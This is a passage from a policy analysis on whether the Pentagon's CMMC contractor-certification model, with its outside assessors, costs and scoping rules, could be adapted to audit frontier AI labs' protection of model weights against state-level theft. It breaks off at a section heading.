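Even at Level 3, a contractor meets CMMC's requirement for a yearly penetration test by carrying out the test, whether or not the testers get in.

Attack testing can check a lab's defenses against some of the attackers RAND defines, but not the strongest. RAND describes the SL3 attacker as a team of ten professionals working for several months on a budget of up to $1 million. A commercial red team can realistically match that, so a test at that level is close to a direct measurement. Matching the SL4 attacker would take 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million. Such a test would be extraordinary, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model could afford it. Nobody can simulate the SL5 attacker, which has 1,000 specialists working for years, and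 a lab learns almost nothing about its security against that attacker when an ordinary red team fails to steal the weights.

Testers also have to obey the law, so a red team cannot bribe or threaten a real engineer to find out how easily one could be corrupted. RAND's experts estimated a 60% to 80% chance that a criminal group's bribery attempt against an average technology company would advance a theft, and a higher chance for the most capable states. A red team can start with an employee's credentials, as RAND recommends at SL3, and show how far a corrupted engineer would get.

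Inspection therefore has a use that testing cannot replace. An assessor can confirm that a limit on outbound data exists, and a well-chosen limit restrains an intruder who has beaten every other defence, even by methods nobody has thought of. The same is true of a limit on how many people can copy the weights. These measures are the most worth writing as requirements because they don't depend on predicting how an attacker gets in.

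The two approaches can be combined if the requirement is about the test's result. A rule could require that no tester reached the unencrypted weights in the past year or, if one did, that the lab closed the route and the same team failed when it tried the route again. An assessor could check this from the testers' reports, provided the testers had access to the designs and code and the lab did not choose which routes they could try.

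Testers for the levels meant to stop state attackers would have to come from the government, or at least know what its intelligence agencies know. The Pentagon has its own teams that attack its networks to find weaknesses. According to Legis1, section 1507 of the 2026 defence law stops it from eliminating some of them without a certification to Congress. But those teams test the Pentagon's own systems, and neither section 1507 nor section 1513 assigns them to test private labs.

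## Does an outside assessor find what a contractor's own report misses?

The Pentagon created CMMC because it believed outside assessors would catch failings that companies miss, or don't report, when they assess themselves. There is plenty of evidence that contractors' promises were unreliable, but much less that private assessors solve the problem, partly because the Pentagon suspended most of their work eight months after CMMC entered contracts.

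### What auditors found at companies that had given their word

The Secretary of Defense requested the audit that prompted CMMC, and the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, carried it out. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), the auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 companies with Pentagon contracts worth $1 million or more. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the contract involved no controlled unclassified information (CUI), or the CUI stayed on government networks. They assessed the other nine and returned to a tenth company from an earlier audit.

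The failings at the nine were mostly basic and involved multifactor authentication, weak passwords, known vulnerabilities, CUI on removable media, and accounts that did not lock after repeated failed logins. The Pentagon had failings too. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying security before an award and did not always know which contracts involved CUI. In one case, neither the contractor nor the Defense Threat Reduction Agency acted promptly when classified information reached a commercial cloud and a webmail server, where it stayed unprotected for almost two years.

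The nine companies were not a statistical sample, so they cannot show what share of the 12,000 companies fell short. But in five audits published between 2018 and 2023, the inspector general found contractors implementing the requirements inconsistently. In a 2022 audit of research contractors, the inspector general found five that did not use automated controls to restrict removable media, four that left inactive accounts open and one with no incident response plan. Contracting officers had again not checked whether the contractors met the requirements.

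These audits show that companies broke a promise to meet the standard. They are weaker evidence about self-assessment scores, which the Pentagon did not require until the interim rule of 2020. Under that rule, a contractor could email the Pentagon a summary score from a Basic Assessment, which the company carries out itself (Code of Federal Regulations 2021). DIBCAC, the Pentagon's own assessment centre, carries out the Medium and High assessments, according to a DIBCAC presentation (Spence 2022). Basic and High assessments use the same 110-point scale, so the cleanest test of CMMC's founding claim would be to compare the two scores for the same companies.

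HCRS (2023), which sells compliance help, announced that audits had found 75% of contractors were wrong when they claimed to meet every requirement, and credited the number to another vendor, FutureFeed. The figure deserves little weight, because both vendors had something to sell and a company that missed just one of the 110 requirements would count as wrong.

### What contractors say about their own scores

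Merrill Research has surveyed defence contractors every year since 2022 for CyberSheath, a compliance services company. MeriTalk's *Study* reports how the average self-assessed score has changed and how many contractors were extremely or very confident in the score they submitted.

| Year | Average score (maximum 110) | Confident that the score is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | – |
| 2023 | −15 | – |
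| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

The latest survey covered 302 contractors, of which 195 were prime contractors, 118 were subcontractors, and 11 were both (Poireault, 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). Only 67% had submitted a score, so the confidence figure for 2026 applies to about 200 companies.

Even the highest of these averages is well below the 88 points required for conditional Level 2 status. The interim rule required companies to post a score but set no minimum, so a company could truthfully post a negative score and still win contracts. Dishonesty was therefore only part of the problem, because the Pentagon also bought from many contractors that admitted, at least to a survey company, that they did not meet the standard.

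Contractors also use the word "compliance" loosely. CyberSheath's *New Study Reveals Only 1% of Defense Contractors Fully Ready* (2025) reports that 69% of those surveyed claimed to comply with the DFARS through self-assessment, though the average score that year was 33. Some may have relied on the Pentagon's old guidance that a written plan was enough. In 2026 only 63% reported using multifactor authentication, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Any of the others that hold CUI would fail Level 2 on that requirement alone.

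Confidence may have dropped because companies raised their scores under pressure without improving their defences to match, or because they learned what the requirements mean and realised that their earlier certainty was unjustified. The second explanation has some support, since the share of contractors who found the requirements very hard to understand fell from 52% to 40% in a year. The survey doesn't establish which explanation is right, but the suspension of outside assessments did not cause the drop, because Merrill did its interviews in May, two months before the suspension.

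A second survey, Kiteworks' *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026), found a very different level of confidence. Kiteworks questioned 273 organisations between 17 and 31 July, just after the suspension, and 96% were confident that their score would survive a review. Of these, only 60% had a current score on file, and only 29% had both a current score and a cloud platform authorised for federal use.

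That last figure is less alarming than it looks, because a contractor needs an authorised platform only if it puts CUI in the cloud. Kiteworks also sells such platforms, and its sample is strange because 64% of respondents said they were at Level 3, which the Pentagon expects about 1% of contractors to need, and 38% were in Europe. The missing scores are harder to dismiss, because a company has no good reason to be confident in a score it has not kept up to date.

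Government audits sometimes catch a false score. In June 2026, LOGZONE Inc. settled a False Claims Act case for $507,144 after a routine audit rather than a whistleblower's complaint, according to Kiteworks.

### How an outside assessment works

The contractor, not the Pentagon, chooses the private assessor and pays it directly. In November 2020 the Pentagon gave a no-cost contract to the nonprofit now called The Cyber AB, which authorises assessment firms and charges them fees. Contractors can find a firm in The Cyber AB's online marketplace, which is still small, with 103 authorised firms in May 2026 (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*).

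A firm must meet 12 requirements before the Cyber AB authorises it to assess contractors, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025). The Cyber AB reviews its finances and ownership, and the Pentagon looks for links to foreign adversaries or financial crime. The firm must carry insurance, have a process for appeals and employ certified staff. It must also pass the assessment it will later give to others. DIBCAC conducts this assessment and fails any firm that misses even one of the 110 security requirements.

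An assessor must first qualify as a certified professional, then complete further training and pass further exams. According to GAO, a lead assessor also needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit.

The conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict about advice. The code of professional conduct requires firms to avoid both actual conflicts and the appearance of them, and to report complete results. Part 170 also bars anyone who has helped a company prepare for an assessment from taking part in that company's certification for three years. But neither rule addresses the most obvious conflict, which is that the company being assessed is the assessor's customer.

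A Level 2 certification then goes roughly like this:

1. The contractor decides which systems are in scope and gives the assessors its security plan. The assessors check that the boundary makes sense.
2. A team of at least two certified assessors reads documents, interviews staff and tests equipment against NIST's 320 objectives.
3. The team marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. One failed objective is enough to fail the requirement. The contractor has a short period, up to ten business days after the active assessment, in which to produce more evidence on a failed requirement.
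4. The team calculates the score, which decides whether the contractor gets final status, conditional status or nothing.
5. A certified assessor who was not on the team reviews the results for accuracy and completeness before the firm uploads them to a Pentagon system.
6. The firm issues a certificate that lasts three years, provided that the contractor affirms its compliance every year. A contractor that disagrees with the result can appeal to the firm and then to the Cyber AB.

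When a company assesses itself, nobody independent is involved in steps two and five. The Pentagon ordinarily sees a certified company's result but not the evidence behind it, so it depends on the Cyber AB having approved the right assessment firms.

### What went wrong with authorising the assessors

The inspector general reviewed 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023. The Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file for two of them, possibly because it lost the documents when it changed computer systems. The inspector general warned that without the signed documents, the Cyber AB could not enforce the code by removing a firm that broke it.

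The Cyber AB authorised four firms without verifying that their quality control leads, the people meant to check the assessors' work, held the required certification. Its chief executive said that it had not strictly enforced this requirement because it did not think the job needed technical skills. Pentagon officials said they had told the Cyber AB about the requirement, but only verbally. (The 2024 rule replaced the post with a more general quality assurance function.)

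The Cyber AB confirmed the employment of staff on a firm's own payroll by asking for a business email address and checking that it matched the firm's usual format. A former employee whose account nobody had deleted would have passed this check, although CMMC itself requires contractors to disable old accounts.

The auditors also watched DIBCAC assess three candidate firms, and disagreed with it about two. Firms had to disable user and group accounts after a defined period of inactivity. One had not defined a period, but DIBCAC passed it because the firm had only two employees. The other had a 90-day limit for individual accounts but none for group accounts, which several people share. DIBCAC passed that firm too because it considered group accounts prohibited, although no rule prohibited them. The inspector general concluded that both firms should have failed.

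DIBCAC's view of the two-person firm seems sensible for security, but the inspector general's seems to be the correct reading of the rule. A pass-or-fail requirement cannot accommodate both views. The disagreement also means that government assessors, the programme's most experienced, vary in how they read the same requirement.

The Pentagon had no process of its own for checking that authorisation worked. Officials planned to rely on ISO/IEC 17011, an international standard for accreditation bodies. The Cyber AB had 24 months to comply with it after the programme rule took effect in December 2024. When the inspector general published its ten recommendations, the Pentagon had completed one and agreed on a way forward for four, leaving five unresolved.

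These findings all concern who is allowed to assess contractors. The auditors did not examine whether any private firm had certified a contractor that should have failed, so the audit gives more reason to doubt the Cyber AB's administration than to doubt the certificates.

### Do the assessors find more?

The most direct evidence comes from the 2026 CyberSheath survey, in which 63% of contractors that had been through a third-party assessment said they passed on the first attempt, MeriTalk reports. Nearly all of them, 97%, had used an outside adviser or service provider to prepare. A company that has paid for advice and then for an assessment presumably expects to pass, so the first-time failures suggest that assessors find things that companies and their consultants miss.

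That inference is limited because the contractors reported their own results, and those that sought certification early were probably better prepared than the rest. A failure may also reflect missing paperwork rather than a weakness an attacker could use. If an assessor rejects a working control because nobody documented it, the assessor has found something the company missed, but documenting the control doesn't make the data safer.

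Some of the benefit comes before the assessor arrives. Tactical Air Support, which flies as the adversary in US military training, thought it was close to ready until an internal review found otherwise. It rebuilt its compliance programme and then scored 110 (Mitchell, 2026, *Tactical Air Support scores perfect 110 in CMMC review*). This is one company's account of its own success, but it fits the small manufacturer's complaint that the useful work is done before the assessment. That could also be a reason to keep the assessment, if companies look this hard only when someone is coming to check.

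Nobody appears to have published evidence that certified companies suffer fewer breaches, though preventing breaches is the programme's purpose. In July 2026 the Pentagon was still asking whether self-assessments improve security in practice, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies would not help much yet. The inspector general found in 2019 that 126 contractors had reported 248 security incidents to the Pentagon from March 2015 to June 2018, or about 74 a year. Spread over the roughly 80,000 companies that were due to need outside assessment, that is about one report per thousand companies a year, so the 2,000 or so certified companies would be expected to report about two a year. Contractors surely missed or concealed many incidents in those years, but even at ten times that rate, only a large effect would be detectable. The comparison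 might also mislead, because a company with better monitoring notices more intrusions and so reports more.

The Pentagon could quickly learn more from data it already has. Many certified companies posted a self-assessed score before an outsider graded them. Publishing the gaps between the two scores, with company names removed and failed certification attempts included, would show how far self-assessment can be trusted and which requirements companies misjudge. This comparison would not measure breaches, but it would test CMMC's founding claim that outside assessors find problems contractors' own reports miss.

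### The outside checks that frontier labs already have

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most companies that sell software to businesses, have commercial security audits. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on whether a company's controls meet a set of general criteria, usually over several months. Both that report and an ISO 27001 certificate are meant to reassure customers about their data, and for both the company has a large say in which systems and controls the auditor examines. A lab could therefore get a clean report on its chat service without the auditor examining its research computers.

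Government cloud authorisation is more demanding. Under FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal agencies, an independent assessor traditionally tests a service against hundreds of controls from NIST's SP 800-53 and tries to break into it. A federal official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Agencies have used commercial AI models through Amazon and Microsoft clouds that hold this authorisation. FedRAMP is probably the closest existing thing to an inspection of weight security, since the authorised service's defences also protect the copy of the model inside it. But the assessor checks how well the service protects government data, and has no reason to ask how many employees could copy the model.

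State law requires disclosure more than inspection. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers describe how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require them to let an outsider test how well they secure their weights. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models, but mainly for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards against misuse rather than for whether somebody could steal the weights.

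None of these checks is designed around a particular attacker. A lab could pass all of them without limiting outbound data, requiring two people to approve access to the weights, or ever facing a red team as capable as the one RAND recommends at SL3. The checks would still save an assessor some work on ordinary matters such as logging, passwords and software updates.

### Who should judge a lab

Private assessors would be quickest to start, but being paid by the companies they assess is a worse problem with AI labs than with machine shops, because a firm that specialised in weight security would have only a handful of possible clients and losing one could ruin it. Contractors mostly complain that CMMC assessors are too fussy, which suggests that leniency is not widespread, though a company that was assessed leniently has no reason to complain.

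There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the way auditors are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and re-measured some of their results. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when about 59% did. The reformed auditors were far less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and their factories cut pollution. The Pentagon could copy this for AI labs by assigning each lab's assessor, collecting the fee and having DIBCAC repeat some of the tests.

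Or it could use DIBCAC from the start. According to DCMA, the Pentagon agency that runs it, DIBCAC has become the main training ground for defence-industry assessors. It has no commercial reason to please a lab. But its experience is with contractors' networks and the NIST requirements for them, so judging a hardware limit on outbound data, or the protection of weights inside an AI chip, would be new work.

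The National Security Agency knows far more about how a state would attack. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center already shares threat intelligence with defence contractors and looks for weak points in their networks, at no charge. GAO reports that about 1,600 participants were using its services in August 2025. Those companies come to the agency for help, and some might stop if it also decided whether they could win contracts.

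A sensible division would have DIBCAC decide whether a lab passes and the NSA supply the attack methods and some of the testers. DIBCAC would record the result, and the details could stay classified. The judgement would still be uncertain at the top of RAND's scale, because the NSA can test a lab only against methods it knows, and a rival intelligence service will have others.

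## What certification costs and whether there are enough assessors

On 13 July 2026, the day the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments, the SBA (2026) said that certification could cost a small company about $593,800. It also said that more than 120,000 small companies would have had to compete for about 100 assessors. The Pentagon had estimated the cost at $104,670 in 2024, but the two agencies were counting different things.

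### What the Pentagon counted

The Pentagon published its estimates with the programme rule of October 2024. Officials from the chief information officer's staff, the CMMC programme office and DIBCAC judged how many hours each task would take and multiplied them by labour rates. According to the Federal Register (2024), a small company that needs an outside Level 2 assessment would spend:

- $20,699 on planning and preparation
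- $45,509 on its own manager's and IT provider's time during the assessment
- $31,234 on the assessment firm, for 120 hours of work by a team of three
- $4,310 on reporting the result and making the first affirmation

Certification costs a smaller company an estimated $101,752, and two more yearly affirmations bring the three-year total to $104,670. The assessment firm receives less than a third of that. The estimate for a larger company is $117,768, the top of GAO's reported range.

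A small company that assessed itself would spend $37,196 over the same three years, so by the Pentagon's estimates the outside assessor adds about $67,500, or $22,500 a year. The added cost is probably a little higher, because officials assumed that every company would pass on the first attempt, and in CyberSheath's 2026 survey more than a third did not.

The 2025 contract rule added very little cost. Officials counted only the time it takes to post a result, affirm it and look up an identification number, at five minutes each per system. They estimated the total for companies at $36 million to $39 million a year, according to the Federal Register, and left assessment costs to the earlier rule.

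### What it left out

Neither rule includes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements at Level 2. The Pentagon reasoned that its contracts had obliged companies to meet them by the end of 2017, so companies had already spent the money or should have. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* calls this assumption "not unreasonable" in substance, but notes that fixing a deficient network can cost more than the assessment. The company may need new login tools, encryption or a separate environment for CUI, and then has to pay for licences, monitoring and staff every year.

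The Pentagon's accounting is legally defensible, but many companies clearly had not spent the money, since the average self-assessed score in the 2024 survey was minus 12. The Pentagon also listed protection from cyberattacks among the benefits of the 2025 rule. Checking companies produces that benefit mostly by making them spend money they would otherwise have kept, so if the Pentagon counts the benefit, it should also count the spending.

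Officials did include engineering costs at Level 3, because no earlier regulation had required its 24 additional measures. The Pentagon would also have to include engineering costs for model weights, because no existing rule requires a lab to limit outbound data or keep its researchers away from the weights file.

### The higher estimates

Estimates from outside the Pentagon are mostly larger and less well explained. Summit 7's *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review* (2026) gives a range for the assessment fee alone, but the company sells compliance services and wants the programme to continue. A white paper, *Impact of CMMC Options for DIB Contractors*, covers readiness and implementation. GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC* gives the widest range and credits it only to unnamed studies.

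| Who made the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2024 | $104,670 over three years | Outside assessment of a small company, with preparation and affirmations |
| Pentagon, 2024 | $37,196 over three years | Self-assessment by a small company, with preparation and affirmations |
| Summit 7 | $20,000 to $50,000 every three years | The assessment |
| *Impact of CMMC Options for DIB Contractors* | $40,000 to more than $250,000 | Readiness and implementation |
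| GovEvents | $150,000 to $800,000 upfront | Assessment and remediation |
| SBA, 2026 | Up to about $593,800 | All compliance costs for a small company with an outside assessment |
| SBA, 2026 | About $388,600 | All compliance costs for a small company that assesses itself |

The SBA estimated that the two kinds of assessment differ in cost by $205,200, three times the difference in the Pentagon's estimates, but it did not explain how it reached its figures. Its independent advocacy office was still gathering basic data that spring. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program Small Business Impacts Roundtable* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026) invited small companies to a meeting on 12 March to report how much certification had cost them.

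Summit 7, which has an interest in the matter, correctly points out that about two-thirds of the SBA's larger figure would remain even without the outside assessor. The Pentagon kept the 110 requirements when it suspended the assessments, so a company that obeys its contract saves at most $205,200 and perhaps only $67,500.

Davies also cited a cost to small and medium-sized businesses of more than $7 billion a year, a figure DefenseScoop traces to SBA data. Spread over 100,000 companies, that is $70,000 each a year, or $210,000 over three years. This is close to the extra cost the SBA estimates for an outside assessment over a self-assessment, so the $7 billion may be only the added cost of outside assessment. The Pentagon's estimates would put that added cost nearer $2 billion a year.

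Even at the lower estimates, the cost hurts a small company that has to pay before it wins any work. CSIS reports that the Pentagon declined to promise reimbursement for repeat assessments. A company on a cost-reimbursement contract may be able to charge the government for some of its security costs, while one on a fixed-price contract has to include them in its next bid. Established contractors with compliant networks therefore have an advantage over newcomers.

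### How many companies and how many assessors

Three estimates circulate of how many companies need an outside Level 2 assessment. In 2024 the Pentagon expected 76,598, about 35% of the roughly 221,000 companies it then counted in the industry. The second estimate, 80,000, looks like that number rounded up. The third, about 118,000, is also 35%, but of the 337,968 companies the Pentagon calculated for the 2025 rule.

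To estimate that new total, officials started with the 32,756 companies that won contracts in an average year and removed an estimated 4,592 that sold only off-the-shelf products. They then doubled the remainder, assuming that two companies bid for each contract, and added five subcontractors for every bidder. They did not adjust for subcontractors that appear in several bids, so 118,000 is probably too high. The SBA's "more than 120,000" is even less plausible, because it counts only small companies and assigns them all to the single phase due to start in November 2026.

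The "100 assessors" are firms, not people. GAO counted 92 authorised firms in December 2025, and another 14 had passed the government's assessment and were waiting for authorisation. By May the number of authorised firms had reached 103. These firms use individual certified assessors, and in December there were 633 of them, including 290 qualified to lead a team. That works out to roughly 120 to 190 companies per certified assessor, which is still a lot, but fewer than the 1,000 that Davies's comparison suggests.

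By August 2026 about 2,000 companies held Level 2 certificates, according to the Cyber AB. Assessors had been working for roughly 19 months, so they had issued about 105 certificates a month. Because a certificate lasts three years, that rate would keep only about 3,800 companies certified at a time. Even if certificates never expired, assessors would need 59 years to reach the rest of the 76,598 companies and 92 years to reach the rest of the 118,000.

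The average understates what assessors could do by 2026. Until November 2025 no contract could require a certificate under the new clause, so most companies had little reason to buy one early. After that, the next deadline was a year away, and large contractors were pressing their suppliers. Summit 7 reports that L3Harris Missile Solutions gave its suppliers about 80 business days to produce certificates. In May a consultant told Host that roughly 1% of 100,000 companies, or about 1,000, had certificates. If that was right, the total then doubled in about three months, or about 300 a month. The estimate is rough, and even at 300 a month, clearing the queue would take about 21 years.

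The 633 assessors were far too few for a full programme. Certifying 76,598 companies every three years means about 25,500 assessments a year. At the Pentagon's figure of 120 hours each, that would occupy nearly 1,500 people full time, or about 2,300 with the higher count of companies.

The Pentagon never planned to certify every contractor at once in Phase 2. Its cost model assumed that 1,926 small companies would get certificates in the programme's second year, which would take about 110 full-time assessors. Summit 7 says the market could already field about 255 teams, and blames the delays on contractors who were not ready. But it also estimates that about 2,300 Phase 2 contracts would need outside assessments. If each contract had five subcontractors, as the Pentagon assumes, they would involve 13,800 companies and need about 800 full-time assessors.

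Prime contractors also added to demand, as CSIS found that they were increasingly asking small suppliers for Level 2 even when the work did not involve CUI, in case it did later. A shortage of assessors was therefore certain once the programme was fully in place, but the Pentagon had not shown that it would begin in November 2026.

### What GAO found in March 2026

Four months before the suspension, GAO warned that the Pentagon had not assessed or documented how it would deal with a shortage of private assessors. Officials explained that such factors were outside the department's control and that they had not known they needed to document them. They expected to handle a shortage by waiving the assessment requirement where it caused problems.

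GAO thought waivers were a poor substitute for a plan. A waiver lets a purchase go ahead but doesn't add to the number of assessors, and frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of checking companies. Pentagon guidance also said waivers would not be appropriate for work that required contractors with security clearances, so those contractors' subcontractors could have been left waiting for an assessment without the option of a waiver.

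During the rulemaking, the Small Business Administration's advocacy office warned that if assessors were scarce, small companies would be the last to get certificates. The Pentagon replied that it remained open to extending the timetable but was not actively considering doing so.

GAO also found that the Pentagon had not planned for the possibility that some companies would leave defence work because of the cost, or that NIST would change the standard. Once the Pentagon adopts a new revision, updating the assessors' training and exams could take up to a year.

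The department's own staff were not ready either. By September 2025 only 267 people had finished the introductory CMMC course for the Pentagon's purchasing workforce. The programme office hoped that 70% of the intended audience, about 113,000 people, would take it within a year of the programme's start.

GAO recommended only that the chief information officer assess these outside factors and plan for them, and the Pentagon agreed. In July the Pentagon cited the shortage of assessors as a reason to stop the programme. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, thought the programme ended more because of the ratio of companies to assessors than because of the cost.

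### The same sums for frontier labs

Very little of this arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a weight-security rule covers ten developers and five cloud companies that host their models, and ten specialists spend three months a year on each company. That is 5,200 hours per company, or 43 times what the Pentagon allowed for a small contractor. These numbers are illustrative but generous.

| | Defence suppliers at Level 2 | Frontier labs and their hosts |
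|---|---|---|
| Companies to assess | 76,598 to 118,000 | 15 |
| Assessors' fee per company | About $31,000 every three years | About $1.4 million a year |
| Full-time assessors needed | About 1,500 to 2,300 | About 40 |
| New equipment | Mostly commercial security products | Hardware limits on data, protected chips, isolated buildings |
| Effect on daily work | Mostly confined to an enclave | Researchers lose direct access to the weights |
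| Expertise the assessor needs | Ordinary network security | AI hardware and the methods of state hackers |

The fee is based on the Pentagon's rate of $260 an hour. Specialists of this kind would charge more, but even at three times that rate, the fee would be about 2% of Gemini Ultra's reported training cost. There would be no queue either, since a single government office could employ all 40 assessors. So cost and waiting times, the two complaints that halted CMMC, hardly apply to frontier labs.

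The security itself costs more than certification, and its cost rises steeply the more capable the attackers a lab wants to stop. RAND expects a security team of 100 people at SL4. If each member cost $400,000 a year, the team alone would cost $40 million a year.

Slower research could cost more than all of this. If a lab spends $2 billion a year on researchers and computing, a 1% slowdown from new restrictions would cost it $20 million worth of research, about 15 times the assessor's fee, and a 5% slowdown would cost it $100 million. Nobody has published a good measurement of the slowdown. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, that stronger security may slow innovation and reduce access to its models. Anthropic said in 2025 that limiting outbound data without interfering with normal operations had been challenging, but it put the limits in place and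 continued to serve its customers.

Labs have a commercial interest in describing security as expensive, and a prudent lab would spend some of the money even without a rule. The Pentagon should count only the costs its rule adds, which might be modest for a lab already near SL3 but would be enormous for a jump to SL5.

Labs would also weigh those costs against what the Pentagon pays. Its 2025 agreements with four AI developers were worth up to $200 million each. A lab might readily accept a $1.4 million inspection for a contract that size, but a rule that slowed all of its research by 5% could cost more than the contract brought in.

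Qualified assessors would be scarce, and more money wouldn't quickly fix that. At RAND's minimum of ten per team, ten labs at SL4 would need 100 people with first-hand experience of state hacking groups. The government would recruit its assessors from the same people, and the labs can pay much more. CMMC's 633 certified assessors would be little help with this part of the work. If updating their training for a new revision of a familiar standard takes up to a year, preparing people to judge a standard that doesn't exist yet will take longer.

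### Small AI companies and universities

A small AI company faces much the same cost problem as a machine shop. If its revenue is $3 million a year, the Pentagon's estimate for an outside Level 2 assessment is about 1% of its revenue over three years, and the SBA's figure for full compliance is nearly 7%. A rule modelled on the frontier labs would be far beyond its means, since a red team of the kind RAND envisions at SL3 could cost $1 million by itself.

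Most such companies have no weights worth that protection. A company that builds a planning tool on a lab's model through an approved cloud service never holds the weights. The cloud company does, and its assessment could cover every customer. Other companies adapt models that anyone can download, so there is little point in guarding the original weights from theft. A version trained on military data may be sensitive because of that data, but CMMC Level 2 already covers it.

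The difficult case is a small company that trains or holds a dangerous model. Section 1513 ties protection to the harm a theft could cause, so the Pentagon could not lower the requirement just because the company is small. The company could rent space in a facility that has already passed assessment, which would be cheaper than building one. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans for the one-off costs of certification, and notes that state grants in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon can already cover CMMC costs. Similar loans and grants could help pay for securing weights, though the sums would be larger.

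Universities mostly study models that are already public, so securing the weights would only add cost. If a rule did cover universities, they would struggle more than companies to comply, because many people share their computing clusters and students come and go every year. Research contractors have trouble with the existing rules, and CSIS notes that all ten in the inspector general's 2022 audit had broken them.

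A few university researchers need to look inside a lab's unreleased model, for instance to study how it reaches its answers. They could work on the lab's own protected systems under the lab's rules, so the university would not have to pay to build its own. The researchers would lose some freedom in which tools they could bring and which results they could take away, and none of the Pentagon's cost estimates for CMMC would include that loss.

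## Does a defence contract reach the place where weights are kept?

CMMC applies to a contractor's computers because of the government information on them. A frontier lab's weights ordinarily belong to the lab, so a lab could earn a perfect score of 110 without an assessor looking at the machines where it trains its models. Section 1513 applies because of the AI system the Pentagon buys, so it reaches further into the lab. But both rules bind a lab only while it wants the Pentagon's business.

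### How a contractor draws the boundary

Before an assessment, the contractor sorts its equipment into five categories. Part 170 defines them, and the Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) explains how to apply them.

| Category | What belongs in it | What a Level 2 assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| CUI assets | Anything that processes, stores or transmits CUI | Checks all 110 requirements |
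| Security protection assets | Services that protect the assessed systems, such as login or monitoring tools | Checks the requirements relevant to that job |
| Contractor risk managed assets | Equipment that could handle CUI but that company policy keeps away from it | Reads the security plan, with a limited check if something looks wrong |
| Specialised assets | Equipment that nobody can fully secure, such as factory machinery and test rigs | Reads the security plan |
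| Out-of-scope assets | Equipment that cannot handle CUI and does not protect equipment that does | Nothing |

A company builds an enclave to put as much equipment as possible out of scope. Suppose 20 engineers at a firm of 300 employees work from Navy drawings. If the drawings sit on the ordinary company network, the assessor has to consider every computer connected to it. If the firm moves the drawings and those engineers' computers to a separate network, the other 280 employees' computers drop out of the assessment. Petronella Technology's *CUI Scope Separation Engineering*, a page from a compliance vendor, calls the out-of-scope rule "the entire commercial case for an enclave".

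The separation can be logical, meaning that firewalls or similar controls stop data passing between connected systems, or physical, meaning that there is no connection and someone has to carry data across by hand. A remote worker's laptop is out of scope if it only displays the enclave's screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements, provided its settings prevent it from handling CUI in any other way.

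The guide quotes NIST's reasoning that a company can protect CUI adequately this way without raising its security elsewhere beyond what it needs for its own purposes. This is sensible when the government cares only about its own information, but it works badly for model weights, because the government also has an interest in them and the contractor keeps them elsewhere.

The guide partly addresses the Cyber AB's complaint that certified companies hesitate to change their systems. A company needs a new assessment if it merges or expands its network, but only the yearly affirmation if it adds equipment inside the existing boundary under the same security plan. A lab could therefore add servers to an assessed building without a new assessment, but connecting a new data centre would probably require one.

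Since the Pentagon suspended outside assessments, a company that draws its enclave too small will usually be the only one to review the boundary.

### One lab with three systems

Imagine a lab that sells the Pentagon access to one model and runs three systems:

- a government cloud, where military staff send the model prompts that contain CUI;
- an office network, with the lab's email, documents and laptops;
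- a training cluster, which stores the weights of the model the Pentagon uses and those of a more capable successor that the lab has not released.

The lab has to protect the government cloud because it handles CUI, so the copy of the weights on the same servers also falls under some outside security requirements. The exact rules depend on the contract. If the lab runs the cloud on the government's behalf as a federal information system, Part 170 does not apply, but the government's security rules for its own systems do. If the lab handles the CUI in another company's cloud, that service must meet FedRAMP's "moderate" standard or an equivalent.

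The office network is partly in scope. Unpublished correspondence about the contract can count as federal contract information, which triggers the 15 basic requirements of Level 1. If support engineers download conversations containing CUI to investigate a fault, their laptops become CUI assets. If the office login system also controls access to the government cloud, it becomes a security protection asset. The lab can avoid most of this by giving support staff remote desktops and using a separate login system for the government cloud.

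The training cluster is out of scope if the lab keeps it separate from the government cloud. The cluster holds no government information and protects no system that does, and Part 170 does not require the lab to document it. The lab does have to move each new version of the model from the cluster to the government cloud. A permanent open link would make the separation harder to defend, but the lab could carry the file across on an encrypted drive. Even if the cluster allowed 500 researchers to copy the weights to their laptops, the lab would lose no points in its CMMC assessment.

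If the lab trained the model further on controlled unclassified information (CUI) in its main cluster, the cluster would come into scope, so a sensible compliance manager would have that work done inside the government cloud. CMMC therefore gives the lab a reason to keep government data out of the main cluster but no reason to guard the models there. The cluster's copy of the purchased model is identical to the copy in the certified environment, so a thief who can steal the first has no need to attack the second.

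The same problem arises when the Pentagon runs a model on its classified networks, which eight companies agreed to allow in May 2026. CMMC does not cover classified systems, which have stricter rules. The military's copy of the weights may be the best protected anywhere, but the lab still keeps the original.

### What section 1513 would bring in

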